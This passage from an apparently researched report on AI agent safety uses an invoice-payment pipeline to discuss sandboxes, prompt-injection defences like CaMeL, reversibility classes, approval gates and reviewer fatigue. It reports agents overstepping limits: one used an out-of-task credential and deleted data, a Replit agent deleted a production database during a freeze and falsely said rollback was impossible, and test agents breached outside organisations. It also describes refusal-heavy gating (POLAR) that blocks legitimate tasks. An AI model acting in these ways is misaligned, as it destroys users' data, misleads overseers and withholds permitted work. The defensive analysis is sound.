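In the survey's more exact definition, each connection between components has a contract, Γ = (*T*, *A*, *C*, *S*), which states how much trust and authority the material crossing it may have, which capabilities it may use and which stored state it may affect. A violation occurs when the material gains more than the contract allows, for example when an email gains the authority to change a bank account. The email's entry into the pipeline is not itself a violation. If one failure leads to others, the survey assigns the case to the earliest violated boundary and treats later violations as the spread of the damage.

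By this rule, a forged invoice email that redirects a payment is a system–environment failure that spreads to execution. PocketOS's loss began at the agent–execution boundary, because no outside text misled the agent before it used a credential from outside its task.

The earliest violated boundary is a good place to look for the cause, but not always the best place for a defence. Strangers can phrase a deception in countless ways, and the invoice company cannot control what they write, but it can control its one connection to the bank. Jing and colleagues find that researchers have better benchmarks for manipulation by users and outside content than for checks on execution, so a designer has less evidence about the boundary where payments are made.

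### Where coding agents place their limits

Coding agents arrange these limits in several ways, according to Mandl and colleagues' comparison of vendor documentation as of October 2026. Claude Code checks individual actions. Its permission modes determine which kinds of action run without the user's approval, and a separate sandbox limits what those actions can reach. Codex also has separate controls for what the agent can technically reach and when it needs approval. Google's Gemini CLI makes the sandbox optional but distinguishes trusted from untrusted folders. In an untrusted folder, the user has to confirm each tool call, and Gemini CLI does not load the folder's own configuration.

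GitHub's Copilot cloud agent edits a separate branch, a copy of the code that does not affect the main version, and has restricted network access. It cannot approve its own changes or merge them into the main version, so a reviewer checks the finished proposal instead of each command that led to it. The invoice company could do something similar by having the agent prepare a payment file in a copy of the accounts, then checking the file before the bank receives it. This arrangement fails if the agent can send emails or change live records while it works, because rejecting the file will not undo those actions.

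Some actions always need approval. Codex requires it for tool calls marked as destructive, and Claude Code excludes certain critical deletions from automatic approval. The Codex rule works only if someone has marked the tool correctly.

Products also differ in what they allow by default. Wang and colleagues contrast Aider, a coding agent without a sandbox, with Codex, whose container has no network access unless the user changes the default. They describe open defaults as convenient but prone to incidents, and closed defaults as safe but likely to get in the user's way. Users tend to widen the limits over time, because each click on "always allow" adds a permission. Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to narrow them again.

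A documented boundary may also fail in practice. In 2026, agents under test at two leading AI laboratories reached the systems of outside organisations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August on a case at OpenAI in which the agents were supposed to be isolated. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. If laboratories with that much expertise can misjudge their own test environments, the invoice company should not assume that its sandbox works just because it is installed. The company should try forbidden connections from inside the sandbox, repeat the test after every configuration change, and monitor outgoing traffic with a separate system.

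### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

The Cowork leak showed that a working sandbox does not stop an attacker who gets the agent to misuse a permitted service. Attackers commonly do this through prompt injection, planting text in a document or email that the model treats as an instruction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that some defences scan incoming text for suspicious phrases, but an attacker can use different ones.

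Developers can also divide the work so that no model both reads untrusted text and decides which actions to take. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) traces this design to the programmer Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model plans actions without reading the untrusted text and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools.

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is the best-known system built on this pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it works as follows:

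1. The planner, a privileged model, receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program specifies which tools to call, in what order, and which results to pass on.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs a fact from untrusted text, it asks the quarantined model and stores the answer as a value.
3. The interpreter attaches labels to each value that record where it came from and who may read it.
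4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it. Policies are short functions that programmers write in advance.

Suppose the invoice company asks such a system to pay all of today's invoices that match an order. The planner writes a program that extracts the order number and amount from each email, looks up the order, compares the two amounts and schedules the payment. One email contains a forged request to change the supplier's bank details. The planner never sees it, so the program contains no step that changes bank details. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that with a fixed plan, an injection cannot add a call, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan will then use the wrong answer.

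A fraudster may need only a wrong answer. If the program takes the account number from the email, a payment that the planner intended to make will carry the false number to the bank. To prevent this, the account number keeps its label as text from an email, and a policy can reject any payment whose account number did not come from the company's supplier table.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a comparable example in which a program takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted label after the quarantined model extracts it. The example's policy accepts an untrusted address but requires the subject and body of the outgoing message to be trusted. For a payment, the company would want the opposite, since the destination matters most. Software can enforce either policy, but someone who understands the task has to choose between them.

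Labels on values can still miss data that affects only which action the program takes. Suppose the program pays at once if the email says the matter is urgent, and otherwise waits until Friday. The payment contains only trusted data in either case, but the email's sender has chosen when the program pays. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that a similar choice can reveal private information, because someone who sees which branch the program took learns something about the data that decided it, even if the program never sends that data. CaMeL's strict mode also labels these dependencies.

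### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

The main test of CaMeL is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs everyday tasks while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks and completes a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss in completed tasks comparatively modest and says it should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

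*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a less favourable test, in which two configurations of CaMeL reduced the success rate of attacks that planted false data from 49.1% to between 23% and 25%. The paper attributes part of this shortfall to a fault in the software, not the design. But the result is also consistent with CaMeL's guarantee, which covers the choice of actions and not the truth of the data. False data is the more familiar danger for a payment company, because an ordinary forged invoice contains no instructions to the model.

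CaMeL is also slow. In the tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), it took significantly longer than simpler defences because the planner has to write a program for each task, rewrite it after errors, and wait for extra calls to the quarantined model. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested CaMeL on 17 computer-use tasks. Output tokens, the units of text that models produce, rose from 13,120 without a defence to 456,105 with CaMeL. The runs with CaMeL cost $5.40 in total, or about 32 cents per task. These runs allowed up to five attempts at each task, so the figures may overstate the tokens and money needed for a single attempt.

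The planner accounted for $3.90 of the $5.40. An invoice company could avoid most of that $3.90 by having the planner write one program and using it for all 1,000 invoices, but it would then have a fixed workflow with a model inside it and lose the flexibility it wanted from an agent. An agent investigating a mismatch may read an earlier email and decide from its contents where to look next. A planner that isn't allowed to read the email has to anticipate that search or leave it out. CaMeL is therefore better suited to tasks whose steps follow from the request than to investigations whose steps depend on what the agent finds.

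CaMeL's protection also depends on its policies. *SoK* (2026) notes that CaMeL assumes a trusted request and correct policies, and that several individually permitted transfers can still combine into a harmful one. Writing the policies is hard to automate. Wang and colleagues cite the system AgentSpec, whose automatically generated rules covered only 70.96% of the necessary constraints.

Later systems extend the idea. *SPA* (2026) deals with agents that keep information between requests, so that a planted sentence stored on Monday could affect a payment on Tuesday. It keeps the labels attached to stored data and completes each plan before any tool runs. Mandl and colleagues describe APPA, which sits between an agent and its tools, checking each call before it runs and each result before the agent receives it. An open-source preview is available.

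Wang and colleagues examined 21 production systems and found that none offered data labels to users. They argue that labels require people to think about where data came from in a way that does not match how they normally work. This is a serious obstacle for a general-purpose assistant, whose users bring new tasks every day. It matters less for an invoice pipeline, where a developer can write the payment policy once and the clerks never have to see a label.

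### Limits for the invoice pipeline

The invoice company can get much of the benefit without adopting CaMeL. It can divide the pipeline into three components with different permissions:

| Component | Can read | Can change or send |
|---|---|---|
| Reader, a model without tools | One email and its attachment | Four fields: supplier number, order number, amount, account |
| Matching agent | Those fields, orders and supplier records | Proposed payments |
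| Payment program, ordinary code | Proposed payments and its own list of supplier accounts | Payments to the bank |

The reader returns each field in a fixed format. If it could also return a free-text comment, it might copy a forged instruction into the comment and pass it to the agent. No component can change bank details, so an employee has to make even genuine changes.

The payment program also blocks payments beyond 50,000 euros per run, where a run is one batch of invoices that the agent handles from start to finish. This caps the loss from any run at 1.25% of the day's 4 million euros, whatever the agent decides, and even if someone has deceived it. The cap works only if the payment program does the counting, because an agent that could start a new run or report its own total could get around the limit.

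Batch size determines how often the cap blocks legitimate work. If invoice amounts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4,000 euros, with many small invoices and a few large ones, a batch of ten averages 40,000 euros but exceeds the 50,000-euro cap about 20% of the time. The program would then needlessly stop around 20 of the day's 100 batches. A batch of five exceeds the cap only about 0.5% of the time, or roughly once in the day's 200 batches. If an employee reviews every invoice in a stopped batch at 3 euros each, reviews cost about 600 euros a day with batches of ten and about 16 with batches of five.

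Smaller batches also mean more runs, and each run has its own allowance. If the company spreads 200 runs over eight hours, it makes 25 an hour. A fault that filled every run to the limit and took an hour to stop could cost 1.25 million euros. The company therefore needs a second cap on the hourly total. Normal payments total 500,000 euros an hour, so a cap of 650,000 would rarely block them and would roughly halve the worst loss.

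Neither cap does anything about the five wrong payments on an ordinary day, which average 4,000 euros each and fit within both limits.

Critics of isolation object that it takes effort to maintain and blocks useful work, and the example partly supports them. Someone has to add each new supplier to the payment program's list, and a genuine invoice for 60,000 euros cannot go through automatically. If the delays annoy people enough, they will look for ways around the boundary, and an easy way is to use a broad token that makes everything work. PocketOS created its token by taking the easiest route through Railway's own steps.

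But a boundary can also save work, as Claude Code's sandbox did by removing most permission requests. Some limits also need much more maintenance than others. A payment cap is a few lines of code that change when the business grows. A supplier list changes whenever the company takes on a supplier, though many companies keep one anyway. Data labels need a policy for every tool, which someone has to revise whenever the tool changes. The company should therefore start with the caps and the account list, which protect the money directly, and add labels only if it wants the agent to act on the contents of emails.

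Expiring credentials reduce some of the maintenance. PocketOS's token was still valid when the agent found it, and nobody had a reason to revoke it because nobody knew how much it could do. If the company's tokens expire after each run, a forgotten one soon stops working, and employees have to extend an agent's access deliberately.

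## Which actions should wait for a human decision

The caps and the account list don't stop the five wrong payments made on an ordinary day. A clerk who looks at the invoice, the order and the delivery record could stop some of them, but if clerks also checked every notice to a supplier, the checking would cost far more than it saved. Requiring human approval for whatever nobody can undo is a common and useful starting point, but "undo" needs defining, and the rule would hold up some actions that aren't worth a reviewer's time.

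### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Database engineers faced this problem before AI agents existed. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) distinguished "protected" actions, which a database must be able to undo if a transaction fails, from "real" actions, which nobody can undo, such as a cash machine paying out money. For mistakes in completed transactions, he pointed to an old bookkeeping rule that accountants never erase a wrong entry, but annotate it and add a new one that offsets it. A later action that corrects an earlier one, such as an employer's second payment to someone it underpaid, is called a compensating action.

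An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if its effects remain but a later action can offset them at an acceptable cost, and irreversible if neither is possible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives as examples creating a file (reversible, by deleting it), booking a ticket (compensable, by cancelling for a fee) and deleting unique data without a backup (irreversible).

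Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The invoice examples here are invented:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act alone | Look up a purchase order |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit a draft payment file |
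| Compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Overpay a supplier whose contract guarantees a credit |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Remove a clerk's access to the accounts |
| Irreversible | Nothing recalls or offsets it | Never act alone | Email confidential prices to a competitor |

Exact restoration requires three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted must already have the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. An agent that changes a supplier's bank details and logs the old ones may meet the first two conditions, but it no longer meets the third once the bank has used the new details for a payment.

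### The commit point

The commit point is the moment after which nobody can fully undo an action's effects from inside the system. Engineers know the idea from sagas, a 1987 method for long processes that cross several databases. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) describes how a saga splits a process into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

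Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return the pivot. Every step before the pivot has a compensating action. The process can only go forward once it passes the pivot, so the remaining steps must be safe to repeat until they succeed. In the invoice pipeline, the pivot is step six. Until then, the company can correct the supplier record and cancel the scheduled payment. Afterwards, it only has to notify the supplier, and it can resend the message if the first one fails. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* advises designers to put irreversible steps after all critical validations. A gate on payments therefore belongs after matching and immediately before the bank receives the order.

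The commit point can come earlier than a designer expects. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that made each change permanent before it returned a result, so a later rollback command could not undo the change. The invoice company would have the same problem if its bank executed payments as soon as the agent scheduled them. The money would then leave at step five, and a gate before step six would be too late to stop it.

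### Hard cases

Deleting a file is reversible if there is a complete, recent backup that the agent cannot also delete. Even then, restoring the backup can erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had a test agent edit a file, made a second edit to a different paragraph on behalf of a colleague, and then restored the saved copy. In all four test files, this removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's edit. A procedure that compared and merged the versions kept the colleague's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the conflict for a person to resolve.

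Sources disagree about whether a sent email can be compensated. Zhai and colleagues say it can, because the sender can send a correction, while *AtomicFaaS* says no later action can compensate for it. The answer depends on what the email contains and who receives it. A correction can make up for a wrong delivery date if the recipient reads it in time, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a confidential attachment. A designer therefore cannot classify every use of a "send email" tool the same way.

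A backup does not help when a secret is disclosed, because the company never lost its own copy. The company can change a leaked password to prevent further use, but it cannot retrieve anything someone has already copied with it. Nor can it make a leaked list of customers' medical conditions useless by changing the list. Waghmare and Sufi allow a company to move other actions into a lower class if it can justify doing so, but never a disclosure.

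A refund can compensate for a mistaken payment, but Microsoft warns that compensating actions can themselves fail and may recover only part of the money, as when an airline refunds a fraction of a fare. The effects of the original payment also last until the refund arrives, and a supplier still waiting for its money may stop delivering in the meantime. Most importantly, an honest supplier that was paid twice will probably return the money, but a fraudster will not. Whether a payment is compensable or irreversible therefore depends on who received it, which the company may have got wrong.

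A series of small edits can be irreversible even if each edit is reversible on its own. Suppose the supplier database keeps the last 50 versions of each record, and an agent makes 60 small corrections to one of them. The agent could have undone each correction right after making it, but the original record is now gone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores a sequence of actions by its least reversible step, which is sensible when one step is much worse than the others. But this score misses losses that result only from the number of steps. The company could save a copy of the record before each run, or limit how many edits a run may make.

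Disclosures can build up in the same way. An agent may read a customer file and later write to an outside address, and each action may be harmless on its own. Waghmare and Sufi's software tracks the whole session and, once the agent has read any data, treats every message to an address the company has not approved as irreversible.

### The argument for gating irreversible actions

The usual argument for a human gate has four premises:

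1. Nobody can undo some of an agent's actions.
2. The company can recognise these actions beforehand.
3. A reviewer will catch enough of the mistaken ones.
4. The loss that the review averts is greater than its cost.

If all four conditions hold, a person should decide before the agent acts. Any of them can be false, and a company can sometimes make the first one false on purpose.

### Making the action reversible instead

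Zhai and colleagues argue that how hard an action is to undo depends on the action, not on the agent's intelligence. For example, a better model cannot recall a settled payment. They conclude that the only remedies are to change the tools, such as by adding a way to cancel, or to postpone the irreversible steps.

Delayed deletion hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period, which moves the commit point from the request to the end of that period. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours. Saving a copy first has a similar effect. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an edit to a private file counts as restorable if the software confirms beforehand that it has saved the earlier version, and the agent can then proceed without asking. However, only 15 of the 59 file additions in their recorded data met the conditions. Saving a file also cannot make a payment or a disclosure reversible.

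New records can go into a holding area first. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a cleaning company whose agent updates job records from forms that employees upload and could overwrite a good record by mistake. A consultant added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake if there are signs of duplicates or overwriting.

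A holding period can replace a gate if someone is likely to notice a mistake before the period ends. When a database disappears, customers complain within hours, so 48 hours is ample. A payment to a fraudster can go unnoticed for weeks, so holding every payment for two days would reveal very little unless the company used the time to alert someone who could spot the fraud. For example, whenever someone changes a supplier's bank details, the company could write to the supplier's old contact address and hold payments to the new account for two working days. A supplier who never asked for the change could then object, and no clerk would have to review changes that drew no objection. This would not catch an invoice for goods that never arrived, because the invoice would not trigger a letter.

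Recovery also needs software that many agent systems lack. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that if a language model has to work out the compensating actions, it can make the same kinds of error as in the original work. Recovery is harder still when several agents work at once, because reversing one agent's changes may require coordination with what the others have done since, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*.

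### Recognising irreversible actions beforehand

In the invoice pipeline, it is fairly easy to recognize which actions should wait for a human decision, because the agent has only a handful of tools and a designer can go through them in an afternoon. It is much harder when an agent can run any command on a computer.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools with their five classes. When one of them reviewed 148 of the labels, he agreed with 75, chose a higher class for 67 and a lower one for six. This is weak evidence for or against the labels, since he was a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested. But some of the disagreements were about questions any company would face, such as whether an outsider might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

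The labels that come with tools are not enough to decide which actions should wait for a human. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their own classes, the results differed from the labels they had given the tools in 118 of 481 cases, partly because no mark exists for compensable actions. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the software. In their tests, closing a browser tab with an unsaved plain-text draft was reversible in Chromium and Firefox, which restored the text when the tab reopened, but not in Safari.

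An agent's own opinion of whether an action can be undone is a poor guide. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), it told the database's owner, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, that a rollback would not work, but he was able to recover the data. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that saved checkpoints had made the recovery possible and that the agent had made up its answer. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore for a whole project, according to The Stack.

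Replit then began separating development databases from production ones automatically, announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, and had the agent consult the company's documentation when users ask about recovery. Its agent had mistaken a reversible deletion for an irreversible one. PocketOS's agent made the more dangerous mistake of guessing that its deletion would affect only a test environment. A designer should therefore classify actions in advance, and the software around the agent should apply those classes.

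When nobody has classified an action, the cautious default is to treat it as irreversible. This caution can keep an agent from completing its tasks, as tests of POLAR illustrate. Before each action that would change something, POLAR searches a handwritten list for later actions that could undo it, scores the result from 0 to 1, and refuses the action if the score is below 0.8. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. On the retail tasks, the score of Qwen3.5-27B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.383 to 0.173. These scores measure completed tasks and don't account for any damage the refusals prevented. A human gate should block less useful work, because a person can approve an action that POLAR would refuse.

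The price of a human gate is the number of interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs and counted how often different rules would have asked for approval:

| Rule | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions stopped for review, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Ask by reversibility class, tracking the session | 1,904 | 29 |

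Sorting actions by reversibility would not have saved reviewers any work compared with the cruder rule of asking before every change. It would have asked before 11 more harmful actions, all because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. The results come from recordings of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no reviewers involved, so they show when the software would have asked for approval but not whether anyone would have refused.

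### When a review is worth its cost

The last two premises can be combined in a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *d* the detection rate (the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops), *L* the loss from a wrong action that goes through, and *c* the cost of one review. Without a gate, the expected loss per action is *pL*. With a gate it is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, plus the cost of the review. The gate is therefore worth having when

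*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

For the invoice company this gives the following results, in euros:

| Action | *p* | *d* | *L* | Loss averted per review | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.005 | 0.6 | 4,000 | 12 | 3 |
| Supplier notice | 0.01 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Change of bank details | 0.05 | 0.6 | 4,000 | 120 | 3 |

Reviewing all 1,000 payments costs 3,000 euros a day and prevents an expected 12,000 euros in losses, though another 8,000 euros a day still goes to the wrong place. Reviewing 1,000 notices would cost the same and prevent 30 euros in losses. The last row covers a hypothetical day on which agents propose 20 changes of bank details, one of them forged, and the forged change misdirects a single payment. Reviewing those 20 changes costs 60 euros, so the company should start with them.

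The detection rate of 60% is an assumption. The payment gate breaks even at 15%, because 0.005 × 0.15 × 4,000 is 3 euros, so it would still be justified with a reviewer who is much worse than assumed, but not with one who approves everything.

Under this rule, irreversibility alone doesn't justify a gate. An email notice to a supplier can't be unsent, but a mistake costs five euros and a review costs three. The deletion at PocketOS turned out to be reversible, but it still left rental companies without their bookings for more than a day. *L* should therefore include both the loss that remains after recovery and the disruption before it. If the company could recover half the money from its wrong payments, the averted loss would fall from 12 euros to 6. If it could recover more than 75%, the gate would cost more than it saves.

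The company can also apply the rule to individual invoices. At the same error and detection rates, a review pays for itself on any invoice above 1,000 euros. With the exponential distribution from the batch example, about 22% of invoices are smaller than that. Skipping their review would save about 660 euros a day in review costs and add about 320 euros a day in losses. But a fraudster who learned of the threshold would send invoices just below it, so the company should still review a random sample of the small ones.

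The rule leaves out the cost of correct payments that reviewers reject or delay, which belongs on the right-hand side. The detection rate may also fall as the number of requests grows, in which case requiring approval for the notices would waste money and make the payment reviews worse. Expected value is also a poor guide to losses that the company could not survive. If one wrong action could bankrupt it, an isolation boundary that makes the action impossible is usually better than a reviewer, since a reviewer who catches 60% of such actions still lets 40% through.

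Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent performs low-risk, reversible actions alone and medium-risk actions without waiting, but a human operator is told about the medium-risk ones. High-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. These tiers are easier to apply than a formula that relies on error probabilities, which a company rarely knows. Taken literally, though, they would require approval for every supplier notice, because a notice can't be unsent. Waghmare and Sufi's policy would do the same if the notice counts as a disclosure. The company should therefore read "irreversible" as "irreversible and costly".

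### How to build an approval gate

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the documentation for its agent-building software, describes the same cycle of saving, pausing and resuming as the LangGraph design. When a tool call needs approval, the software records it without executing it, and the run can resume even if the decision takes days.

For the payment gate in the invoice pipeline, the steps would be as follows:

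1. The software saves the case: the invoice, the matched order, the proposed payment and everything the agent has done so far.
2. It shows the clerk the exact amount and account, with the original invoice, the order and the delivery record.
3. The clerk approves or rejects that payment. The approval covers no other payment, and it lapses if the amount or the account changes.
4. If the clerk doesn't answer within, say, four hours, the request goes to a second clerk.
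5. If nobody answers by the end of the day, the software refuses the payment.
6. After an approval, the software checks that nobody has paid the invoice in the meantime, then sends the payment and continues to step seven of the pipeline.

For the second step, AWS recommends showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning along with the action, its likely impact and the history of the run. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends showing only the exact proposed action and the context the reviewer needs to evaluate it. OpenAI's narrower approach seems safer for invoices, at least at first sight. An agent misled by a forged email will give a fluent explanation of why the new bank details are correct, and the clerk needs the documents to be able to challenge it.

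Refusal by default suits payments because a late payment usually does little harm. OpenAI gives the same advice for cybersecurity work, where the system should refuse if the review times out. Refusal would be the wrong default when inaction does harm, such as when a failing machine needs to be shut down. AWS refers to a "safe default" without requiring it to be a refusal. It also recommends logging each decision with the reviewer's name and reason, and monitoring the length of the queue.

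OpenAI also warns that some of its automatic checks run only for the first agent in a chain, or only for the one that produces the final answer. An agent in the middle could send a payment without either check running, so the gate belongs on the payment tool itself.

### Guarded commits

A gate of this kind still fails if the agent can act without it, or can change the payment after the clerk has approved it. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a design that addresses both problems. Approvals go into a ledger, to which software can add records but in which it cannot alter them. A separate program, the commit adapter, holds the only credential for the outside action. Before it acts, it checks four conditions:

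1. The path that the workflow actually took includes the required kind of approval. An approval on a different branch does not count.
2. The decision used the version of the company's rules, and the state of the ledger, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The action is identical to the approved one. The software compares hashes, short codes that change if anything in the content changes.
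4. If the approval reuses an earlier decision or comes from an automatic rule, it meets the conditions that the company set for this, for example that the circumstances match and the original reviewer's authority is still valid.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. It can use an approval only once in a transaction. At the invoice company, the payment program that holds the bank login could be the adapter. If a clerk approves a payment of 4,000 euros to one account and the agent then substitutes another account, the hashes differ and the adapter blocks the payment. If the bank's reply doesn't arrive, the adapter retries with the same unique payment number.

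The paper's experiments test the record-keeping more than the protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues took 271,035 records of past human decisions about agents' code changes, machine translations and writing suggestions, and reconstructed what the ledger would have contained. In all 252,386 cases where the reviewed content survived, they reproduced its hash. They also ran the program that checks for missing approvals on 999 artificial workflow plans, and it accepted every sound plan and rejected every plan with a planted fault. They describe this as a unit test of the algorithm, which does not measure whether anyone could get around the gate in practice.

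A further experiment measured the share of reviews a company could skip by reusing an earlier decision whenever the recorded circumstances were identical. It was 0.9% for code changes, 16.8% for translations and 72% for writing suggestions. But the reused decision differed from the person's actual decision for about 38% of the writing suggestions that would have skipped review. An additional rule let short, apparently low-risk translations through without review, and about 63% of the decisions it added differed from those of the human editors. Many of these differences may be matters of style, so the percentages are not error rates. Reusing decisions is risky for invoices because two cases can look identical when the record omits what distinguishes them. For example, a regular supplier's bill may match last month's in every field even though this month's goods never arrived.

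The design proves that someone with the right authority approved this exact action on recorded evidence, but not that the approval was correct. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare it with an approval system already in use, so nobody knows how many bad actions it would stop that ordinary gates let through. The design also depends on keeping the credential away from the agent. They note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's credentials within reach, in which case the agent could bypass the adapter.

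### Human gates in published workflows

In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) looked for human gates in 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a platform where users build automations by connecting steps on a screen. Each workflow is a file listing its steps and connections. They labelled the steps that call a language model, those that act on an outside service and those where a person decides, then traced the connections from each model for up to six steps. They counted a workflow as human-gated if any route from a model to an outside action passed through a human decision.

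| Route from the model to an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through a human decision | 167 | 2.78% |
| Through automatic checks or branching only | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| With neither | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No route found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

Of the 4,268 workflows in which a model's output could reach the outside, 3.9% had a human gate. A workflow counted toward that figure if it had at least one gated route, so some of these workflows also have ungated routes.

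The files show how people designed the workflows, but not how often a step runs, what the model produces or whether a reviewer ever rejects anything. Many public workflows are tutorials or templates, and a company that adopts one may add an approval step. Companies' private workflows are missing from the study. The method can also overlook human control outside the file. For example, one workflow in the study has no approval step but saves replies as email drafts, so a person presumably decides whether to send them.

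A low share also doesn't mean that the other workflows need gates. The most common task in the sample was generating text, and for a routine message to colleagues, the cost rule would lead to the same decision as for the supplier notice. Judging whether 2.78% is too low requires knowing how much harm the ungated actions can do, which Tang and colleagues did not measure.

Two of the workflows they describe include a human gate. One sends a model's draft to a reviewer by email or chat. If the reviewer approves the draft, it is published; if the reviewer rejects it, it goes to a separate handling step; and if the reviewer doesn't respond, the decision goes to a manager. The other workflow tracks invoices. A model extracts the fields, and ordinary code repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with existing records. Only ambiguous cases go to a person, who marks the invoice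 as paid or unpaid or archives it. This keeps the number of reviews small, but the code does not compare the extracted fields with the original document, so if the model misreads an amount and the result looks plausible, no one is asked to check it.

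## What human reviewers catch and how much they can handle

The payment gate covers its cost only if the clerk stops at least 15% of the wrong payments. The gate's log is not enough to tell whether the clerk does, because it contains only a name, a time and a decision. A clerk who compared the bank account with the supplier's file leaves the same entry as one who clicked "approve" without reading.

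### What a reviewer needs

An effective review takes information, competence, time, authority to refuse and attention. The software will record an approval without any of them.

Approval requests often leave out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and the files they work on, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script. The invoice equivalent would be a request to approve payment number 48213 that doesn't show the account or delivery record.

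Competence means knowing the work well enough to recognise a fault. A clerk who doesn't know that a supplier ships in two instalments cannot tell a late second delivery from a missing one. The clerk also needs time to make the comparison, which takes three minutes in the example. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back staged actions. A clerk with a "reject" button has less authority in practice if they have to defend every refusal to an impatient manager.

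Staying attentive is harder, partly because reviewers often have another task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent's user has to judge the safety of each step while trying to finish a task.

### Automation bias and rare faults

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a position paper that reviews research on automation, Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people agree more often with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. A clerk whose screen opens with the agent's proposed payment faces both problems.

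Human reviewers get worse at catching errors when a system is reliable, because vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, declines when there are few faults to find. If one invoice in 200 is wrong and a clerk reviews 20 an hour, the clerk sees a wrong invoice about once every ten hours, and around 45% of eight-hour days contain none. A clerk who approves everything will be right 99.5% of the time, and an ordinary day gives them little reason to stop.

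Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate, comes from the number of requests, not the rarity of faults. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. Fatigue and the loss of vigilance when faults are rare need different remedies. For example, sending a clerk fewer invoices reduces fatigue, but it improves vigilance only if a larger share of the remaining invoices is wrong.

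The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, but people learn to handle those cases by doing the routine work. A clerk who used to match every invoice by hand knew which suppliers round their totals and which send duplicates. After some years with the agent, the company may be asking clerks who have never matched an invoice to judge the ones the agent could not handle.

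Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that overseeing AI systems itself wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They reject the objection that people will adapt as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act. Their evidence includes users' own reports and early studies of other AI-assisted work, such as essay writing, so it gives little indication of how fast a payment clerk would lose skill. Researchers have better measurements of what reviewers miss within a single session.

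### The experiment with 1,053 testers

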